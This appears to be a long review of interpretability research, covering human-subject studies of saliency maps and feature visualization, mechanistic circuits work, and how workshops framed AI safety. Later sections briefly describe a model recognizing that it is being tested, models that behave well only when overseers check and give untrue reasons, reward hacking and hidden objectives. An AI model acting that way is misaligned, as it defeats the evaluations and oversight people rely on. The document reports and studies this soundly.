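Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps. Grad-CAM is post-hoc, while BagNet is a readable model that scores small patches of the image and adds up the scores. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, are also designed to be readable, and they compare parts of the bird with patches from training images. ProtoPNet adds up the similarities, and ProtoTree uses them to choose a path through a decision tree. Rudin helped develop ProtoPNet, so the study also tested her view that designers can build some readability into image models.

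In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation, and picked the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time.

| Method | Believed a correct prediction | Believed a wrong prediction | Picked the correct one of four, when the model was right |
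|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions they saw with explanations. The researchers conclude that explanations lead people to believe predictions even when they are wrong. The study can't show that the explanations caused this, because no group worked without them, and some participants may simply have been inclined to agree with a computer. The researchers reasoned that participants with neither labels nor explanations would have had nothing to judge. The study shows more clearly that the explanations, especially those from Grad-CAM, did little to help people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

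Grad-CAM did much better when people could compare four maps side by side, but only if the model was right. When the model was wrong, participants picked the correct species 26 percent of the time, about the same as guessing, though they identified the species the model had chosen 54 percent of the time. The maps therefore gave people some information about the model, but almost none that helped them correct it.

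For the prototype model ProtoTree, participants' ratings of how similar the matched image parts looked had almost no relationship to the model's own similarity scores (a correlation of 0.06). A model that displays its comparisons is still hard to follow if its measure of similarity doesn't match what people see.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hides the similarity values and sorts the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these models work. It also calls detailed ratings of vague concepts unreliable. The first objection is reasonable, since participants judged simplified explanations. For ProtoTree, which makes as many as ten decisions per bird, they worked through only the last two. But the full versions had overwhelmed people in pilot tests, and the criticism doesn't affect the heatmap results.

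Participants still valued explanations, even though these had often failed to help them spot mistakes. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percent more accurate before they would choose it for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9 percent more accurate for a high-risk use such as driving.

### Maps that teach people to predict a classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured how well saliency maps teach people to predict a classifier, a form of simulatability. Participants studied examples of the classifier's outputs, with or without maps, and then predicted its outputs for new images without maps. The score for a method after $K$ examples is

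$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's output for a new image $x$, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who studied $K$ examples with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is that of a person who studied the same examples without them. A score above 1 means that the maps helped. The researchers tested people after 5, 10 and 15 examples and combined the results into one score.

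The design avoids some problems in Hase and Bansal's study. Each person took part in only one condition, so improvement from practice could not be mistaken for a benefit of the explanations, and participants could look back at the examples during the test. Another group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the picture without using the classifier, to test whether any map would help by making people pay more attention.

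The first dataset contained huskies and wolves, as in Ribeiro's test, where the classifier relied on the background. The second contained leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by overall shape. The third used ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and contained two kinds of fox that the classifier often confused. About 240 people completed each test, about 30 per condition.

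| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

(An asterisk marks a significant improvement over no map.)

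People who studied Grad-CAM maps predicted the classifier's output correctly about 82 percent of the time on huskies and wolves, compared with 62 percent for people without maps. This is one of the clearest benefits in these experiments. The unrelated map did not help, so extra attention can't explain the benefit. None of the maps helped people predict the classifier's output on the foxes.

Colin and colleagues think the difference arises because a saliency map shows which part of an image the classifier uses but not what it responds to there. A viewer can guess the rule when the map highlights snow, but when it highlights a fox's ear, the viewer still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to the ear's width, color or pointed tip. The researchers tested this idea by computing how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes look, and found that the maps helped less when the regions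 were more alike.

The explanation is plausible and consistent with Rudin's complaint about saliency maps. But each dataset had only one classifier and one pair of classes, so the correlation comes largely from comparing three tasks that also differed in other ways. Testing the same classifier on many pairs of classes would be more convincing.

### Computed scores and human benefit

Colin and colleagues also found that faithfulness scores, which came from tests that erase the highest-ranked pixels, did not predict which maps would help people. On images of huskies and leaves, some of the best-scoring methods were among the least useful. The researchers note that the scores depend on what replaces the erased pixels, so the tests may measure faithfulness poorly, and the result doesn't necessarily mean that faithful explanations are bad for users.

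Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared a different kind of score with people's performance. They asked 320 laypeople to decide whether a classifier had labeled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap made with Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation. Others saw a heatmap that marked the most prominent object without using the classifier, or three similar training images with the predicted label.

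| What people saw with the confidence | Correct, ImageNet | Correct, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the main object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, which covers everyday objects as well as animals, the training images were more useful than Grad-CAM. For example, pictures of brightly colored lorikeets make it easy to see that a bee-eater is not one. As with the foxes, explanations were least useful where the classes looked alike. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either the training images or Extremal Perturbation than with the confidence score alone, because a wrong breed can look almost identical to the right one.

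These averages depend on an unusual mix of images. The classifier's label was wrong for two-thirds of them, including many the researchers had subtly altered to fool it, so anyone who rejected every label would have scored about 67 percent. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice, people who saw training images did best on dog breeds, with about 83 percent correct. The mix of cases had also mattered in the studies of fraud analysts.

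The computed scores compare a heatmap with a hand-drawn box around the object. One of them, the Pointing Game, checks whether the heatmap's brightest point lies inside the box. The strongest correlation between any of the three scores and people's accuracy was 0.22, and most were close to zero. Some images had as few as two viewers per type of map, and accuracy figures that rough tend to weaken a correlation. But Kim and colleagues also found near-zero correlations between scores of this kind and people's confidence in the predictions, so a high score gives little reason to expect that a map will help people.

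### Pictures of what a unit responds to

HIVE focused on help with individual decisions, so it left out methods that describe a network as a whole. Researchers at the University of Tübingen tested one of these methods, feature visualization.

An image network processes a photograph in layers, each containing many units. In these experiments, a unit is a filter that scans the image for a pattern, such as stripes or a dog's face, and its activation is a number that measures how strongly it responds. Feature visualization creates a synthetic picture that makes one unit respond as strongly as possible. It begins with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels:

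$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \nabla_x a(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $a$ is the unit's activation, $\nabla_x a$ is how the activation changes with each pixel, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The basic procedure produces noisy pictures, so researchers add rules that make them look more natural. Chris Olah and colleagues developed a popular version in 2017. Critics worried that the added rules made the pictures more attractive but less accurate.

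Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested Olah's version with a forced-choice task. Participants saw up to nine example images that strongly activated a unit and, in most versions, others that activated it very little. They chose which of two new photographs would strongly activate the unit. The examples were either synthetic images or ordinary photographs, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline.

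In the first experiment, ten people were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic pictures and 92 percent with photographs. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. Without examples, they did little better than chance (50 percent). In the second experiment, 23 people scored 72 percent with synthetic pictures and 91 percent with photographs under the same arrangement. Experts did no better than laypeople, and units researchers had picked for their clear visualizations were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

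The synthetic pictures did contain useful information, because people did far better with them than without examples. The comparison with photographs might seem unfair, since the test items were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that users mainly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images. This is a good answer for that purpose, but supporters of feature visualization also claimed that a synthetic picture isolates what causes a unit to respond. Photographs may not reveal whether a unit responds to dogs' eyes or dogs' faces, because the two nearly always appear together.

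Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a gray or colored square covering a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants looked at example pictures and tried to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to eyes should realize that covering the eyes will reduce its activation most.

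| Example pictures | Correct |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both kinds, or photographs blurred outside the key area | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Each condition had 50 crowdworkers. The synthetic pictures again helped somewhat, but not significantly more than the other examples. Even the blurred photographs, which pointed people to the important area, worked no better than ordinary ones. Two of the researchers also did the task, and their results followed the same pattern. The experiment provides no evidence for the special causal insight that supporters had claimed, at least for this version of the method and the network on which Olah's group had developed it.

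### Whether larger networks are easier to read

Larger networks might be easier to interpret one unit at a time, because they could give each pattern its own unit, whereas a network with few units may have to use each one for several unrelated patterns. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They applied the first forced-choice task to 767 units from nine networks and collected over 130,000 answers from more than 1,900 crowdworkers. The networks ranged in size from 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet, used in the earlier experiments) to 89 million. Some had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million.

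People answered correctly about 80 percent of the time for every network when the examples were photographs. Synthetic pictures were consistently less helpful. No other network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. The newest types seemed slightly harder to interpret, though most differences between networks were not significant.

The 80 percent figure also overstates how well people understood the units, because the task used the photographs that activated each unit most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose photographs that activated the units less extremely, people's performance fell sharply. A person may recognize the pattern that activates a unit most without knowing how the unit responds to the images it usually processes.

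The study is strong evidence about these image networks, but even the largest is far smaller than a modern language model. It also tested units one at a time. Newer methods, including the sparse autoencoders that some auditors used, look for features spread across many units, which people may find easier or harder to recognize. Researchers could test this with the same task, which requires only a number for how strongly a feature responds to each image. The Tübingen experiments show that user studies can test explanations of a model's internals as well as of its decisions, and that laypeople can take part.

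## Why this research left the inside of models aside

Most experiments on explanations showed people a model's outputs or attributions. The table compares twelve of those described so far.

| Study | Participants | Model | What people saw | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and Tan | 80 crowdworkers per condition | Linear text classifier | Outputs, attributions, similar reviews | Decisions |
| Yin and colleagues | 3,793 crowdworkers | Models for speed dates | Outputs and stated accuracy | Following the model |
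| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 3,800 crowdworkers | Linear regression | Outputs, with or without internals (coefficients) | Predicting, following and correcting the model |
| Hase and Bansal | 32 undergraduates | Two neural networks | Outputs, attributions, rules, examples | Predicting the model |
| Buçinca and colleagues | 285 crowdworkers | Simulated AI | Outputs, similar plates or recognized ingredients | Predicting the AI, decisions, ratings |
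| Bansal and colleagues | 1,626 crowdworkers | Models for reviews and logic questions | Outputs, attributions, written reasons | Decisions |
| Chu and colleagues | 1,058 crowdworkers | Image model | Outputs, attributions | Age estimates |
| Kaur and colleagues | 11 data scientists, then 197 | Additive model or many decision trees | Internals (the additive model's curves) or attributions | Finding planted problems |
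| Sunnie Kim and colleagues | 50 crowdworkers in each of 19 studies | Image networks | Attributions or matching image patches | Judging predictions |
| Colin and colleagues | About 240 people on each of three tasks | Image classifiers | Outputs, attributions | Predicting the model |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | 200 people | Image networks | Outputs, attributions, concept scores, training images | Willingness to recommend the model |
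| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | Over 1,900 crowdworkers | Nine image networks | Internals (pictures of what a unit responds to) | Predicting a unit's activation |

All twelve experiments recorded what people did or chose, and at least eight relied on crowdworkers. Only Kaur's group gave professionals a task close to their own work. These are well-known experiments, not a random sample, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

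Three of the twelve studies showed people a model's internals. Two of these used readable models, whose internals were a few coefficients or curves. Only Zimmermann and colleagues showed people what happens in parts of a large neural network. Two other studies are borderline, because Adebayo's concept scores come from a network's activations and some of the bird models compare image patches as part of their computation.

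### Five possible reasons

One possible reason is the view, held by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, that interpretability should be "defined by user behavior", which lets researchers study it without examining a model's internals. Two of those colleagues, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, made the same case in a 2021 chapter, *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*. They call a system intelligible if the people with a stake in it can understand and monitor its behavior as far as their goals require. They add that for some people and goals, understanding the dataset or the performance figures may matter more than understanding the model.

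The researchers put the definition in writing, which is direct evidence for this reason. But the definition only makes internals optional. In the apartment experiments, some participants saw the coefficients and others didn't, because earlier researchers had often assumed that transparency helps but had rarely tested it. The Tübingen group also measured behavior, and it did so while studying units inside networks. The definition therefore allowed researchers to leave internals out, but it doesn't explain why most of them did.

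Practical limits may explain more. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose laypeople because many people who use models or are affected by them are laypeople, and chose housing because it is familiar. Such participants can't absorb much in one session. Slack's participants struggled to run a network with three hidden units by hand, and the full prototype explanations overwhelmed people in Sunnie Kim's pilot tests. These results are direct evidence that complete internals are too much for a short study. But at least half the experiments in the table used neural networks, so a study could use a complex model as long as the display was simple. The Tübingen group made internals simple enough for crowdworkers by asking about one unit at a time.

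Researchers also tended to look for the cause of a failure in the user. The apartment group suspected information overload, and Buçinca's group suspected that people skipped the explanations. Unfaithful explanations could not have caused the failure in the apartment study, because the coefficients were the model, but they could cause failures in studies that use post-hoc explanations. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach warn that post-hoc explanations may not reflect a model's true behavior, and that some methods give dissimilar explanations for similar inputs. They compare such explanations to justifications rather than causal accounts. Yet their main recommendation is to begin by finding out who needs to understand the system and why, which would not make an unfaithful explanation more accurate.

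However, other experimenters did blame the explanations. Adebayo's group tested whether saliency maps respond to known faults, and Colin's group concluded that the maps show which parts of an image influence a network's output but not what features the network detects there. We can therefore only infer that these diagnoses steered the field away from model internals, and the record only partly supports that inference.

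The evidence about funders and reviewers is the weakest. DARPA's testing requirement and European data-protection law created pressure for explanations to be useful, but neither is evidence that funders or reviewers rejected work on models' internals. Demanding usefulness doesn't rule out such work, since some researchers who study internals also demand usefulness.

The last possibility is that researchers interested in internals worked elsewhere. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two communities that studied them. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and their main conference added an interpretability track in 2020. A separate community, concerned about risks from advanced AI, shared most of its work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops until mid-2023. Some of its members argued against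 publishing at all because they thought publication could speed up dangerous capabilities. Charities in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money where it does the most good, gave millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability.

This is good evidence that the communities were separate, but "went elsewhere" suggests that these researchers had once been in HCI. Many of them came from outside machine learning. The communities also had some contact. Chris Olah, who led early work on the internals of image networks, first presented his approach in a keynote at a 2019 workshop on visualization. He later thanked Martin Wattenberg, an invited speaker at WHI in 2018, for comments on it.

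The written definition and the separate venues are the best-supported reasons. They are also connected, because researchers who could study interpretability without looking inside models had little occasion to meet people who studied only the internals.

### Interpretability as a natural science

Olah's group also had a different idea of what counts as good evidence. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, March 2020) compared interpretability to a science that has not yet agreed on what to study or how to judge results. It noted that people with a deep-learning background wanted benchmarks, while people with an HCI background might want user studies. Both standards tend to measure whether a method is useful. The paper proposed studying a network as a biologist studies an organism, by testing falsifiable claims about it.

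They thought this was too hard for a whole network, so they studied small pieces. A feature, in their sense, is a property that a unit or a combination of units responds to, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. In the network they studied, InceptionV1, each unit adds up the activations in the previous layer, multiplied by weights, and outputs zero if the sum is negative:

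$$a_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i w_{ij}\, a_i\Big)$$

Here $a_j$ is the unit's activation, $a_i$ the activation of unit $i$ in the previous layer, and $w_{ij}$ the weight between them. The formula leaves out an added constant. A researcher who knows what the earlier units respond to can try to infer from the weights what the later unit responds to. If she is right, she should be able to predict the effect of editing a weight.

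Their main example is a family of units that seem to detect curves, each at a different angle. InceptionV1 is another name for GoogLeNet, the network on which the Tübingen group later tested people. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the units really do detect curves:

| What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|
| Generated pictures that activate a unit strongly | The pictures contain curves |
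| Looked up the photographs that activate it most | They show curves at the expected angle, and weaker activations go with less perfect curves |
| Drew artificial curves | The unit responds near its own angle, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners |
| Rotated a photograph | The unit stops responding as the detector for the next angle starts |
| Read the incoming weights | Positive weights lie along a curve and connect to simpler curve detectors at similar angles |
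| Traced where the unit's output goes | Later units use it to detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces |
| Set all the weights by hand to follow the same rule | The handmade detectors behave much like the originals |

None of these seven tests requires a user. Together they are strong evidence that a unit detects curves, because one that only happened to respond to curved objects in photographs would be unlikely to pass them all. Olah and colleagues admit that a detector might still respond to something else in rare cases, and that they don't understand many of the smaller weights.

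"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) acknowledges several problems with studying a network's internal parts. Some units respond to several unrelated things. One, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. The paper offers only anecdotal evidence that different networks develop the same features. Understanding one circuit also reveals little about what the whole network will do, though the paper expresses the hope that researchers could eventually build up from circuits to behavior.

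The three standards therefore accept different evidence:

| Standard | Evidence in favor of an explanation | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | It scores better than other explanations on a fixed test | Whether the score measures anything true or useful |
| User study | People predict, decide or find faults better with it than without it | Whether it correctly describes the computation |
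| Natural science | Predictions based on it come true, for example after a change to the weights | Whether anyone can do anything useful with it |

The natural-science and user-study standards conflict most over whether to trust the researcher's own judgment. The apartment experiments were a warning against doing so. By contrast, a 2024 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the series that some of Olah's group continued at Anthropic, argues for careful observation over early reliance on metrics. In one of its examples, summary statistics made a new way of training a feature-finding method look promising, and only direct inspection of the features showed that the statistics were misleading.

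Both warnings seem right, because they concern different mistakes. A researcher who inspects features can notice that a metric has stopped measuring what it should, but cannot tell by introspection whether a loan officer would benefit. Inspection is also a weak way to confirm a claim about the network itself. In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) object to concluding that a unit detects something because its visualization looks like that thing, which they say confuses a hypothesis with a conclusion. Reading and rebuilding the curve circuit answers their objection much better than looking at visualizations does.

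*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a formal definition that requires a mechanistic explanation to be falsifiable and to trace causes through the network from start to finish. A saliency map alone doesn't meet that definition, however much it helps people.

### How people on different sides describe the split

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which researchers increasingly distrusted. Experimenters such as Chu and Adebayo also had doubts about these methods, and their user studies were partly another response to the same problem. They tested saliency maps on people, while Olah's group studied the network's weights.

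Saphra and Wiegreffe focus mainly on another division, between mechanistic interpretability and the older NLP research on internals. They write that studying circuits was a real departure in computer vision. But NLP researchers were already examining neurons and other internal parts of language models when Olah's group turned to language in 2021, and some complained that the newcomers were rediscovering published methods. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) adds the newcomers' reply that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into a model's behavior.

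Saphra and Wiegreffe trace four uses of "mechanistic". In the strictest, it means finding the causal steps inside a network that lead from input to output. More loosely, it can mean any study of internals, any work by members of the newer mechanistic community, or all research on interpreting AI. The technical boundary has blurred, and some mechanistic researchers now use gradient-based attribution, the kind of method Olah wanted to distinguish his work from.

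Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a dispute that doesn't involve HCI researchers, so their history can't show why people who ran user studies ignored models' internals. It does show that researchers can split over culture and venues even when their methods are nearly the same.

Räuker and colleagues reviewed more than 300 works, focusing on what they call inner interpretability. They left out methods that attribute an output to parts of the input, though they did not consider these less valuable for safety. They were interested in inner methods partly because a system's behavior alone may not reveal that it is hiding something.

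They called the status quo in interpretability research "largely unproductive", complained that researchers showed off hand-picked successes in small models, and wanted methods tested on randomly chosen or deliberately difficult parts of a network. Experts had sometimes needed many hours to explain how a small network did a simple task. The critics thought a good test would measure whether a tool helps people do something useful with a model, such as finding a flaw that someone else has planted in it. Adebayo's and Kaur's groups had already run user studies of this kind.

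Wortman Vaughan and Wallach reach a similar position from a different starting point. They think researchers have to do more than borrow findings from social science. Researchers also have to interview the people concerned, learn how they think the system works, and then test whether an explanation lets them do what they want to do. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach call for close integration between machine learning and HCI. They also acknowledge that people in machine learning most often want to understand a model so they can find and fix bugs. Their example is the pneumonia model, where researchers noticed the mistake about asthma because they could read the model's rules.

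Both papers judge an explanation by what it lets somebody do. Räuker and colleagues focus mainly on engineers, whereas Wortman Vaughan and Wallach also include managers, regulators and rejected applicants. This difference probably accounts for much of the disagreement about model internals, because an engineer can spend months learning to read a circuit, while an applicant wants an answer in one letter.

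### Whether there was a drift at all

An HCI researcher could object that nobody drifted away from internals, because the field had never claimed to study them. Much of the record supports this. The 2018 citation map already showed research on intelligent systems, which included user tests, as separate from interpretable machine learning. Yin and colleagues openly called for less attention to model internals. WHI, the one meeting that might have drifted, still listed internals as a topic in its 2020 ICML call.

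Showing that explanation research drifted away from model internals would require evidence that a shrinking share of it examined them, or that particular researchers stopped doing so. The reviews discussed earlier counted user tests instead. Work on internals also grew in the same years, so both kinds of research may have grown without a shift from one to the other.

The objection is therefore right about most individuals and probably about HCI as a whole, but it is less convincing as a defense of explanation research in general. Researchers who tested explanations on people usually took their methods from machine learning and rarely examined the network. Those who did examine networks seldom tested their findings on other people. Few in either group asked whether an accurate account of part of a network would help a developer or an auditor.

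The internals shown to participants in "Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability" were the coefficients of a linear regression that predicted apartment prices, and they fit on one screen. Olah's group studied the weights and activations of neural networks, which took thousands of hours. The poor results from showing coefficients to laypeople are therefore weak evidence about what specialists can learn from a neural network.

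### Signs of reunion

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would instead work on practical safety problems and measure its progress with proxy tasks. For each proxy task, the team asks whether success would convince them that they had moved closer to the real goal. The food experiments raised the same question about the task of predicting an AI's answers.

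The team's main regret concerns sparse autoencoders, on which it spent much of 2024. It judged versions partly by how accurately they reproduced the original activations, but found it hard to say what a better score meant. The team learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoders to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not. Colin's group had found a similar problem with computed scores for saliency maps.

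The team's example of success comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehavior on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had become much better at recognizing when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a pattern linked to this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misbehavior rose to about 8 percent. The technique had a practical benefit, partly repairing a test that had stopped working, even though nobody fully understood the model.

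This brings part of the field closer to the demand for usefulness, but not necessarily to user studies, since researchers can see whether that rate changes without testing explanations on people. The natural-science view still has defenders. In a comment on the DeepMind post, one reader argued that major discoveries tend to come from curiosity, and that people can rarely predict how a breakthrough will be useful. The team does not claim that ambitious reverse-engineering should stop.

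*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) offers a second proposal, suggesting that people could learn about a language model by talking with it. People from both sides worked on the paper, including Been Kim, who helped run WHI, and Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability at DeepMind. In "agentic interpretability", the model keeps track of what the user knows, offers help without waiting for questions, and adjusts its explanations over several turns. The idea resembles Miller's view of explanation as a conversation.

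Been Kim and colleagues want to judge such conversations by their results, such as whether developers debug a model faster. They expect this to be difficult because each person's replies change the explanation, so no two participants see the same one. Language models could replace people in some tests, to a limited extent. The proposal relies on hypothetical examples, so whether it works is unknown.

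They also concede that a conversation may miss important behavior if the model is deceptive, and that methods that examine internals may suit high-stakes safety work better. They imagine combining the two by having researchers question a model while altering its internals, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A false account might then conflict with what the researchers see inside the model. This would address the main weakness of the Frogger rationales, which sounded reasonable but weren't checked against the agent's computation.

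People have also begun to use mechanistic tools in tests with a practical goal, such as Anthropic's 2025 search for a model's hidden objective. Guo and colleagues apply their method for valuing explanations to both mechanistic interpretability and decision support. They treat a summary of a network's activations like any other explanation, so measuring its benefit to real people still requires an experiment that compares how they perform with and without it.

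Some recent work studies how well AI systems, rather than people, can interpret models. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) presents models designed for AI agents to interpret and uses language models to test how readable they are. It leaves open whether people would also find them readable and suggests user studies as future work.

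## What became of safety concerns

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim gave safety as one reason for wanting explanations. Workshop organizers kept using the word afterward, usually to mean preventing harm from a model's mistakes or from people trusting it too much. Researchers in technical AI safety also worried that a model might pursue a goal nobody intended, and that users would not be able to tell from what they saw of it. The experiments on explanations provide good evidence about over-trust, but they were not designed to detect a model with an unintended goal.

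### What the organizers meant by safety

The 2017 NeurIPS workshop *Transparent and interpretable Machine Learning in Safety Critical Environments* named three areas of concern: healthcare, autonomous systems, and complaints and liability in industries that rely on data. In 2019, the organizers of an automated-driving workshop at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, called black-box models an enormous risk in that field and complained that researchers mostly just tried to improve performance. iMIMIC, a workshop on medical images, connected interpretability with "AI safety in healthcare" because explanations could help physicians decide whether to follow a prediction.

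In 2019, ICLR, another machine-learning conference, hosted a workshop on debugging models. There, "safety challenges" meant systematic mistakes in decisions about jobs, bail, parole and lending. The bank's model would be unsafe in this sense if it kept refusing loans to self-employed people who would have repaid them.

The HCXAI organizers were more concerned with how people and organizations respond to a model. The table sets their concerns beside the others, using the bank as an example:

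| Concern | What could go wrong at the bank | Where it came up |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in critical uses | The model keeps refusing a group of people who would repay | Workshops on driving, medicine and debugging |
| Over-trust | Loan officers accept refusals they should have questioned | HCXAI, 2021 and 2022 |
| Manipulation | The bank shows applicants only the reasons that discourage complaints | HCXAI, 2022 |
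| Accountability | Nobody answers for a wrong refusal | HCXAI, 2022 |
| A wrong objective | The model finds a way to score well that the bank would never have wanted | Technical safety research |

The organizers of the 2022 NeurIPS workshop on human-centered AI put "reliable, safe, and trustworthy" first in their definition of the subject. Accountability, governance and privacy each have a heading among the workshop's 15 themes, but safety does not.

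A few posters at NeurIPS went further than the call. Sean McGregor and two co-authors discussed the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms that AI has caused. Joe Kwon wrote about systems that optimize a stand-in for what people value, such as a streaming service that maximizes viewing time as a proxy for entertainment. He pointed out that such systems also change what people value, and argued that engineers need to consider both effects to build safe AI. His poster is close to the last row of the table, but it is about an objective that a company chose and could look up.

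### What technical safety researchers worried about

The organizers of the 2019 ICLR workshop *Safe Machine Learning* (SafeML) wrote that current algorithms often optimize for objectives that are misaligned with human preferences. They expected this to get worse because more advanced systems could find cleverer ways to optimize a badly specified objective.

The organizers of the ICLR Safe ML workshop divided the field into specification, robustness and assurance. *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) describes specification as defining a system's purpose. This covers fairness and reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. Robustness means that the system withstands disturbances. The organizers placed interpretability under assurance, where they asked how to tell before release whether a system works as intended, even without a formal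 statement of what it should do. Doshi-Velez and Kim had made almost the same argument for explanation when they wrote about incomplete goals.

Technical safety researchers also considered a harder case, in which a capable model learns that it does better when its overseers are satisfied, and so behaves well whenever they check. It might then also give reasons that satisfy them, whether or not those reasons are true. This is partly why Räuker and colleagues wanted methods for examining a model's internal workings.

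### Safety as one value among several

Two papers at the 2022 NeurIPS workshop on human-centered AI addressed safety directly. One of them, *Beyond Safety* by Fiannaca, Bennett and two colleagues, argues that developers who focus only on preventing harm can neglect other things people care about. All four researchers worked at Google on technology for people with disabilities. They use "safety" mostly to mean filters that stop a model from producing harmful or offensive content.

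The main example is a device that speaks for people who cannot easily talk, such as some people with ALS. Typing on these devices is slow, so a language model that completes sentences could help a great deal. But a filtered model may not complete a sentence that contains a curse word or mentions smoking, so the user has to type it in full or leave it unsaid. Users also need to talk frankly to their doctors and intimately to their partners. In an earlier interview study, people with ALS valued sounding like themselves so highly that they would do extra work for it.

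Safety can also mean opposite things to different people. Blind Americans from minority backgrounds did not want an AI to guess the gender of people in pictures, because it might misgender someone. But blind women in India said they wanted to know the gender of bystanders, because approaching a strange man for help could be dangerous.

Fiannaca and colleagues propose value-sensitive design, an HCI method in which designers find out what everyone affected by a system values and look for conflicts before they build it. A developer might then be able to adjust how strictly a model filters its output. A company could choose a strict setting for a public chatbot, while the maker of a speech device could let its user choose the setting. Fiannaca and colleagues reject making people prove a disability to get a less restricted model, because this would invade their privacy. Explanations would show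 users which values guided the design and help them deal with unforeseen conflicts.

The argument is convincing for the speech device, where the person who chooses the setting is also the one speaking. It is harder to apply when the risk falls on others, such as bystanders who lose privacy when a camera describes them to a blind user. The researchers recognize this conflict but do not say how to settle it. They also assume that developers can build whatever the people affected agree on. Technical safety researchers doubt this, because a setting labeled "strict" is useful only if the model is still strict in situations nobody has tested.

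### Value alignment as a misunderstanding

The other paper, *Revisiting Value Alignment Through the Lens of Human-Aware AI*, starts from the technical problem of value alignment, which is roughly how to get an AI to do what its users really want. Sreedharan and Kambhampati call this one of the central safety problems. They criticize most solutions for sidelining the human or making unrealistic assumptions about how people interact with AI, and they propose describing the problem with a framework originally developed to generate explanations.

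Later papers make the argument explicit. *Human-aware AI* (Sreedharan, 2023) gives the example of a robot that makes tea. In one case, the robot pours cold water over a tea bag. The user expected hot water, so she asks for an explanation, and the robot tells her that it can't handle a kettle safely but can heat the cup in a microwave. In another case, it uses poor tea bags. She hadn't asked for good ones because they were on a shelf right next to the robot, and she didn't know that it couldn't reach them.

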